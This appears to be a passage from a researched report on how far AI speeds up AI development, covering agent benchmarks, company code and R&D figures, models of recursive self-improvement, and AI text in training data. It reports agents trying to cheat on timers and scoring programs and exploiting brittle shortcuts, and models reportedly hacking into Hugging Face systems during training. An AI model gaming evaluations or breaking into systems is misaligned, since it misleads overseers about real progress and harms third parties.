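|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,290 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Human record | 2,600 | 100% |

Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the human record. It had reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours, so it made about half of its progress after that. METR's agents also improved as they spent more, but their total gains were far smaller. The two tests aren't directly comparable because the optimiser contest began with much more room for improvement and Prime Intellect lists only each model's best result. Still, the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 suggests that METR's estimates may already be too low for the newest models.

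Public contests may soon be less useful as tests. The talk *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026) proposed using speedruns to train models as well as test them, with a reward for beating the last record. A model trained this way could do very well on speedruns without being equally good at unfamiliar problems. Models may also remember published records. In METR's early runs from an older starting point, Opus 4.7 mentioned "known speedrun improvements" and applied them. METR therefore started its main runs from a recent record and found no sign that the models knew about later ones.

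### Gains that exist only in the score

Agents can raise their scores without finding a better method. METR had to put the timer and the scoring program out of the agents' reach after some agents tried to cheat on early versions of the task. In the final version, agents could not misreport the running time, invent a good result or start with a model that had already been trained.

The agents still found shortcuts. One stopped improving part of the network as soon as the error came within 0.001 of the target. Another trained only until the error just reached the target. Both tricks saved time under the rules, but the contest's maintainer would have rejected them as too brittle. He judged about 70 per cent of the ideas from the two best models good enough to accept, though he described the changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. His favourite was GPT-5.5's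 faster way of loading data, which it found by examining the timing of each training step.

Random variation in timing can make a program look faster than it is, even if nobody cheats. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its program. If all 650 had been equally fast and the agent had timed each one once, the best measurement would typically have been about three standard deviations better than the average. An agent that kept the program with the best time would then have recorded an improvement that didn't exist. METR therefore ran each promising program at least 40 times, which cuts the random error by a factor of more than six.

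Companies can't afford to repeat a leading model's months-long training run 40 times, as they could a two-minute run on eight chips, so they have to test most ideas on small models. An agent that searches harder will also find more tricks that work only at small scale.

### People working with AI

METR's comparison leaves out the most common arrangement, in which a person works with an AI system. A good researcher might use an agent for the easier improvements and work on the harder ideas personally, and the two together could do better than either alone.

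AI tools can also slow developers down. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, randomly assigning whether they could use AI tools for each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

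A follow-up suggested a speed-up, but METR didn't consider the estimate reliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, the results would understate the benefit. In its 2026 cost comparison, METR still says an accurate experiment of this kind is very difficult to run.

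### A research problem with a score

Agents have also outperformed people on a problem that required experiments rather than faster code. In April 2026, Anthropic published a test in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak model does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The researchers measured how much of the gap each method recovered:

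(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80, a result of 70 recovers half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in about a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. In the example, these results would be scores of about 65 and 79. If each person worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as much working time, so the test doesn't show that the agents achieved more per hour. But a company with many chips could run 800 hours of agent work in parallel.

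People chose the problem and how to score the results, and the agents proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another. The method didn't transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic uses in its products, which is a serious shortcoming if the purpose is to improve those models. The agents also scored 97 per cent, so even a far better group could gain only three more percentage points on this test.

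### Research questions without a score

Anthropic calls the supervision project open-ended, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, class it with tests that a computer can score, because the agents always had a number to improve. The researchers wanted to know what happens when agents have no such number.

Researchers had earlier tried to answer this question by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 passed review for a workshop in 2025. But conference review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

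Kirgis and colleagues instead obtained two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data that differ from the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper, but not the methods or findings. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credits, and web access. Some of the original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

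The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed faults on rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People helped mainly by fixing a bug in the agent software, extending the deadline and asking for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

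The agents chose reasonable first ideas, similar to the original researchers' early approaches, but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and abandoned them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required type could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

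An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which didn't help much. If AI systems can recognise poor research better than they can avoid producing it, the generation-verification gap extends from short answers to whole research projects, and developers could use AI reviews as rewards in training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

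Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. This agent found real data for its experiments but spent its whole model budget in just over two days and failed in most of the same ways. The researchers found no significant cheating in any of the runs. The agents tended to withdraw attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, perhaps partly because they had no single score to raise.

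The experiment covered only two questions, which is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The researchers published the reviews and are testing newer models next. They couldn't use Fable 5, the strongest model, because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in AI research. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had failed. These problems limit how far the result applies to other questions and models, but they don't make the two papers look good.

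### How much research needs human judgement?

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement separately. It found 129 moments in its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It then showed several models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

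Anthropic picked those moments because the person had made a mistake, which favours the models. In 127 other cases where the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. An AI system can therefore give a useful second opinion to a researcher who has made a mistake without being ready to take over the researcher's decisions.

How much this limits a takeoff depends on how much progress comes from such decisions. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents can do most of the work even if people continue to choose the direction. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be essential to faster AI development.

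Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, would still limit the speedup. If choosing the research direction takes 5 per cent of a team's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the team works at most 20 times as fast. In Davidson and Houlden's accounting, a 20-fold increase in the pace of software progress would produce about ten years of AI progress in one. Progress couldn't speed up beyond that unless AI systems also learned to choose the direction well or people found a way to choose it faster.

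## Company records: how much AI speeds up AI development

Controlled tests leave out everyday work, which people and AI systems do together. AI companies can observe that work directly, and in 2026 some of them published figures about it. AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before. These figures don't yet show that progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips. The companies also choose what to count and what to release, so it matters how they define each figure.

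### Who writes the code

In May 2026, Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80 per cent of the code it merged, or added to the company's shared code. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code itself. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure covers only lines that reached production and that Anthropic's records can trace to Claude. It may be too low, because the records have gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

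OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for his company in April, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *RSI Is the New AGI*. His figure covers code that OpenAI's models wrote or helped to write, which is a looser standard if a person rewrote much of that code.

The number of lines merged per engineer per day is more informative than either percentage. The percentages don't measure speed, because AI could write most of the code without making progress any faster if engineers still produced the same amount. At Anthropic, the number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code, and rose more steeply in 2026 when Claude began to work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times its 2024 level.

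### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. AI also makes it worthwhile to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic didn't save four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

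Other parts of the job may not speed up at all. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer from the eightfold figure how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become, and noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. To see why the assumptions matter, suppose engineers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If each advance requires fixed amounts of both, their output could at most double, even if writing code took no time. If they then produced eight times as much code, at least three-quarters of it would add nothing to their output.

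If extra code can partly replace the other work, the gain is larger. For example, an engineer might run ten quick variants of an experiment instead of thinking for a day about which one to run. Suppose this trade-off leaves engineers still dividing their time equally between coding and other work. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If coding took only a quarter of their time, it would give about 1.7 times the output.

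Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equally good, though not all agree. The company also reports that Claude Code succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without correction. This method could miss a mistake that the engineer discovered a week later.

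### Research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

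By August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 task types, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

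Using Claude for both steps is a weakness, because the two models may overrate or underrate Claude's work in the same way. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent may also make the change look more sudden than it was. A task counts towards the "leads" figure only once it reaches AL4. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of them up to it.

The index doesn't measure speed either, but we can estimate the speedup it might imply. Suppose each percentage is the share of time that people would need for that work without AI. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took people no time and the other work took as long as before, the team would work about 1.35 times as fast. If people also did the 64 per cent at AL3 in half the time, the team would work about 2.4 times as fast. The work that Claude shares with people could therefore add more to the team's speed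 than the work it leads.

### OpenAI's spending on coding agents

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Inference means running a trained model, in this case to write code for OpenAI's own staff. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less.

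More recent data suggest that this growth has continued. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A 100-fold rise in six months requires doubling slightly faster, about every 27 days.

These figures measure OpenAI's spending on AI-assisted research, not the results. The company presumably expects the spending to be worthwhile, but in METR's speedrun test, each increase in the agents' budgets brought a smaller gain. Researchers may also use agents freely because they don't pay for them.

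The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI's September post on automating research also mentioned a pause in some training, after the company found that its models had hacked into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a startup. Pauses like this can delay a new model even if AI makes each researcher faster.

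### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

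METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research, with access to staff and to the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The investigators used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. According to The Indian Express, they found that the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

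METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This means software progress must have sped up by more than total progress did. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from compute and half from software, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulations. If compute's contribution continued at its old pace, software progress would have to become 2.8 times as fast to make total progress 1.9 times as fast.

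METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which people used mainly as a research assistant. "Most" could mean just over half of the extra 0.9, in which case AI raised the pace to about 1.45 times the old rate and other causes, such as a larger staff, accounted for the rest. It could also mean nearly all of it, in which case AI alone nearly doubled the pace. Anthropic's August statement was about AI's contribution, so the 1.9, which includes other causes, doesn't directly contradict it.

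One year is also a short period for detecting a new trend. If an index usually rises by 12 points a year and a single breakthrough adds 11 more, it rises by 23 points that year, about 1.9 times the usual amount, but by only 12 the next. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern, with one jump at Claude Mythos. The pattern no longer fits when METR includes three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. Including them raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in a recent Claude Haiku system card, to about 1.9.

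Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up research. He defends the redactions by saying that the details could help other companies go faster, and promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

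The finding matters for safety because companies use such estimates to decide when they need stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. In its November findings, METR describes such a case at Anthropic, whose models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, although people still direct the work.

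METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Any damage from training on model-written data was too small to stop Anthropic's average scores from rising faster than before. But those scores mostly reflect well-specified tasks, so a loss of rare knowledge could go unnoticed.

### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

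A company could double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. For acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement has to lead to a further improvement that is at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three terms:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. If the product of the terms is 0.6, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency eventually produces a further gain of 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent. The feedback more than doubles the original improvement, but it can't keep progress accelerating. If the product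 is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

The first term is the same r as in the earlier growth models. Those models assumed that AI did all the research and that doubling efficiency doubled the number of AI researchers. Under those assumptions, the other two terms multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the present, when people still do part of the work and a better model may fall far short of doubling research effort.

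One way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency, research staff, and the computing power available for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. If research effort as a whole grew at that rate, r is about ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

The third term comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's data, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a tenfold increase in algorithmic efficiency would also add about 15 points, because either change multiplies a company's effective compute by ten. They define capability as the exponential of the index, so the elasticity is 6.5.

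This leaves the second term, for which there is hardly any direct evidence. If r is 1, the term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional index point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

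### Where the 9 per cent comes from

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect from two moments in Anthropic's history. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the meantime, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.

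A fourfold gain over 16 points means each point multiplies productivity by 4^(1/16), or 1.09. Multiplying 1, 0.09 and 6.5 gives about 0.6, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they find the result reassuring.

However, the calculation is extremely rough. The gain in productivity comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gain in capability extends to Opus 4.8. The survey also asked about people's own output, but research needs experimental compute as well as labour. The table shows how the product changes if we alter one assumption at a time.

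| Assumption | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.6 |
| Staff became twice as productive, not four times | 0.3 |
| Labour accounts for only half of research effort | 0.3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, not threefold | 0.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year | 1.2 |
| Productivity rose to 1.5 times over the first 10 points and 4 times over the last 6, and only the last 6 count | 1.1 |

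The two growth rates for efficiency come from published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The lower one covers only the pretraining of the largest models, and the higher one covers the whole development process. The last row is a hypothetical example of how an average can seriously mislead, because the feedback may have been weak when AI could do little research and much stronger for the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been increasing, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

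METR's November findings give some reason to think the 9 per cent is out of date. Staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At the threshold, productivity doubles every 4.5 index points. If the newer model scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, the staff's answers would imply the feedback had become strong enough. But METR collected these answers through informal polls and interviews, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

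In a note published by METR, where they work, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. The calibration is better evidence about which numbers matter than about whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

### A second estimate from research budgets

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the second term without relying on people's reports of their own productivity. If a company divides its budget efficiently, an extra dollar brings the same benefit wherever it is spent. Using 1 per cent more of an input that takes up 10 per cent of the budget then increases research effort by about 0.1 per cent. So the share of the budget spent on running AI systems shows how much additional AI labour would help.

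A smarter model can also replace a larger number of weaker ones. Estimates based on a 2023 study by Epoch AI imply that raising a model's index by one point has about the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of it. Multiplying that percentage by inference's share of the research budget gives the second term. If inference takes 10 per cent of the budget, each index point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and the product of all three terms is 0.1 to 0.2.

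With these numbers, inference would have to be at least half of the research budget to reach the threshold. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore looks much further away than it does in the survey. But the trade-off between smarter models and more numerous ones may have changed since 2023, and no company publishes its inference budget as a share of all research spending. OpenAI's 100-fold increase therefore matters, even though it measures only an input. If the increase continues, AI labour will account for more of the research effort, and further improvements in AI will have a larger effect.

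The same 100-fold increase in inference over six months complicates the estimate of r, the returns to research, because it makes research effort grow much faster. If efficiency is still only tripling every year, r is now below 1. Cunningham and colleagues left out the growth in inference because inference was probably still a small part of total spending and because their estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024.

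### Why the acceleration might be narrow or short

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are needed to keep the feedback going. AI systems could therefore keep getting better at optimising code, and perhaps at mathematics, while improving slowly at work where success is hard to measure. They might also run short of data for learning such work.

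A narrow acceleration would not be a hard takeoff if AI remained below human level at many other things. METR's finding of doubled progress mainly concerns well-specified tasks, so it is weaker evidence about broad capabilities. But narrow progress may lead to broad progress. An AI system used only to improve a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

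An acceleration could also stop because AI improves only some of the algorithms that matter. By Amdahl's law, if two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, making one free would only halve the total. A kernel that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to bring the biggest gains first where testing is cheap, such as making a model run faster, and smaller gains where testing is expensive, such as designing a new architecture. They call the temporary acceleration this would produce a "growth spurt".

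The estimate of 6.5 may be too high for a company with a fixed amount of training compute. Hans Gundlach and others found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. If better algorithms help mainly when models also get larger, they will add less once models stop growing. However, companies may have found such algorithms because they were building larger models. With fixed compute, AI researchers might look for and find more algorithms that work well in small training runs.

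Data could also limit the third term if good text runs short or model-written text degrades the supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite conflicting views on how likely this is. Anson Ho and others argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the data they have. Beren Millidge argues that most of it consists of better data, including better filtering and more material for training after pretraining. If he is right, AI systems could still sustain progress by designing new reinforcement-learning tasks, but mistakes in those tasks would matter more.

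### What companies could publish

The most useful missing figures are the shares of research spending that go to staff, data, experiments and inference. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on inference. For experiments, they cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on work other than final training runs. The estimate doesn't show how much experiments limit progress, because it leaves out salaries and what the experiments were for.

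Companies could also publish how much compute they used to train each model. Outsiders have had only uncertain estimates since 2024, so they can't reliably tell how much of a model's improvement comes from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs. METR could separate the two at Anthropic because it had access to private data. Companies could also report the share of technical advances that AI systems produced, which would be more informative than the share of code they wrote.

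A randomised trial would give the best estimate of the second term. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress. Studies that compare work with and without AI can't provide this estimate, because the test depends on how much one more index point adds. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute to find out how well one can replace the other. They propose a cheaper version that varies AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

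## AI-generated material in real training data

In most of the experiments that ended in collapse, each model trained almost entirely on its predecessor's output. Developers who train on the web are in a better position. About a quarter of the pages they can collect contain AI-written or AI-edited text, and they still have what people wrote before language models became common. They also add synthetic data on purpose, but usually in ways that add information from a human document, a stronger model or a test. No released leading model is publicly known to have become worse because of recursive training, although outsiders can't see most of what they would need to check this.

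### How much of the web is AI-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. Common Crawl is a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for training language models. In the last snapshot, an estimated 24 per cent of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

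These figures cover every page in a snapshot, including old ones, so the AI share of new pages is probably higher. Visokay and colleagues cite research by Graphite in which the AI share of new English articles levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. The overall share can still rise as new pages are added to older ones that people wrote.

AI detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. If both error rates are known, a simple formula corrects for them:

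AI share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The main detector flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text online. On one benchmark, it caught 72 per cent of fully AI-written English texts. If it flagged 25 per cent of a set of pages, correcting for false positives and missed AI text would put the true AI share at about 30 per cent. Visokay and colleagues made a similar correction, but with separate error rates for different types of page.

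Their 95 per cent interval, from 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, looks too narrow for the evidence. They used a second detector on pages containing English, but their fitted model implies that it barely beat chance on them. The result therefore depends mainly on one detector, whose detection rate was measured on benchmarks, not on real web pages. That rate ranged from 66 to 100 per cent across English benchmarks, which would put the AI share in the example between 21 and 33 per cent. The detection rate for other languages was only 36 per cent.

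AI text is also spread unevenly. The estimated share was 33 per cent on English-only pages and 17 per cent on pages with no English. It was 30 per cent on .com sites and about 6 per cent on .edu and .gov sites. It was 12 per cent on the sites with the most important incoming links and 28 per cent on the least connected sites. A developer who favours well-known sites will therefore collect less AI text. But the least connected sites belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and may be the only source for many rare facts.

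The danger of collapse still looks small for a model that trains on this mixture. In the simple mixing calculation, if 76 per cent of the data were human text, each training generation would remove 76 per cent of the remaining discrepancy, leaving about 1 per cent after three generations. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, learning slows only when more than half of each new batch is synthetic. If the AI share of the web kept rising by 8.1 points a year, it would pass half around the end of 2029. A developer who added only newly written pages would reach that share sooner.

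### How much public code is AI-written

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) measured AI use in programming with a classifier that distinguishes AI-written functions, the self-contained blocks of a program, from human-written ones. Most of the human examples were Python functions from 2018. To produce the AI examples, the researchers had one language model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier scored the AI-written one higher about 96 per cent of the time. The researchers then corrected their totals with the formula above.

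*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), in its final version in the journal *Science*, covers more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. That figure is for the end of 2024, before coding agents became common, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*. The classifier's examples of AI-written code came from only three OpenAI models, so it may be less accurate on code from other models.

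More recent studies count the traces that AI coding agents leave, such as a line crediting Claude in a commit (a saved set of changes). Many agents leave few traces or none. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories in several ways and found 850,157 commits involving Claude Code by late 2025. Searching for the agent's own account, the method most adoption studies use, found only 28,154 of them.

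Results also depend on what researchers count:

| Source | What was counted | Share with traces of AI |
|---|---|---|
| *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) | Commits to 5,682 repositories behind widely used software, August 2025 | 0.48% |
| The same | The same repositories, July 2026 | 5.32% |
| *Agentic Much?* (2026) | 128,018 GitHub projects, February 2026 | 22–29% |
| Amplifying (2026) | 1,990 recent pull requests (proposed changes to a project) | 17.8% |

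A project can show traces of an agent even if people wrote nearly all its code, so the figures for projects and commits aren't comparable. The low share for widely used software suggests that established projects contain less AI code than new ones, though undeclared use could explain part of the difference. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents were already ubiquitous in its sample of new projects and had written almost all the code in many of them.

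Much public code passes tests or human review before publication, unlike the programs in the recursive experiments. This protection is weaker when AI systems do the reviewing. Song and colleagues cite evidence that AI reviewers miss many problems that human reviewers notice.

### Do newer crawls make worse training data?

A direct test is to train identical models on web crawls from different years. Hugging Face did this for FineWeb, a dataset it released in 2024, by training two small models on each of 96 crawls. The newest crawls gave some of the best results. Hugging Face also counted expressions typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "as a large language model". These became much more common after ChatGPT's release, and models trained on crawls with more of them tended to perform better.

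The correlation doesn't show that AI text improved the models. Newer pages may have been better for other reasons, or ChatGPT's style of explanation may have suited the benchmarks. The test is also out of date. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 7 per cent of .com pages contained AI text in early 2024, around the time of FineWeb's newest crawls, and that the share has since more than quadrupled. The benchmarks measured average performance after one round of training, so they could not show a gradual loss of rare facts.

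In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text deliberately contaminated with AI output. They found no loss of accuracy from the contamination, but only at a small scale. Repeating the FineWeb comparison with crawls from 2025 and 2026 would be more informative, especially with a test of rare facts.

### Synthetic data that developers make on purpose

Developers often have a model rephrase human documents, for example as questions and answers. The facts come from the documents, so this isn't a closed loop, although the model can introduce mistakes or leave things out. In Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2, a model that trained ten times on the same passages answered 23.8 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, while a model that trained once on each of ten rephrased versions answered 28.9 per cent.

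Textbook-style data are closer to a closed loop, because the model writes explanations and exercises largely from its own knowledge. In 2023, Microsoft trained phi-1, a small code model, partly on such text from GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 was a different, larger model, and most of the other training data was human code. While developing phi-4 in 2024, Microsoft found that models trained only on synthetic data did worse on tests of knowledge and invented more facts, so it kept web text in the mixture.

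In distillation, a model learns from the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, to improve smaller models. The weaker model gains abilities it didn't have, so its errors don't necessarily build up as they do when a model trains on its own output. But a company can't use this method to improve the strongest model in the world, because there is no stronger model for it to learn from.

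When Meta developed Llama 3 in 2024, the two smaller models improved at programming after training on the largest model's output. But in early experiments, training the largest model on its own output didn't help and could make it worse. Meta responded by running the generated programs and using the results to find and correct errors, which added a check from outside the model.

The best amount of synthetic data depends on its type. In 2025, Feiyang Kang and others trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures. With large datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook-style text alone gave clearly higher errors in many subjects. The best share of rephrased text was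 usually around 30 per cent.

Kang and others found no sign of collapse with rephrased text at the scales they studied, but mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns theory predicts. This is consistent with rephrased text taking its information from existing documents, while more of the information in textbook-style text comes from the model that generates it. But the experiment covered only one generation of training on synthetic data, so it doesn't show whether a 30 per cent share of rephrased text would remain safe if every new model rephrased text for the next.

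### Keeping AI text out

Common Crawl still has its snapshots from before 2022, which are almost entirely human text. But they contain nothing about later events, software or research. Developers need recent text to cover these, and they have to decide which of it to trust.

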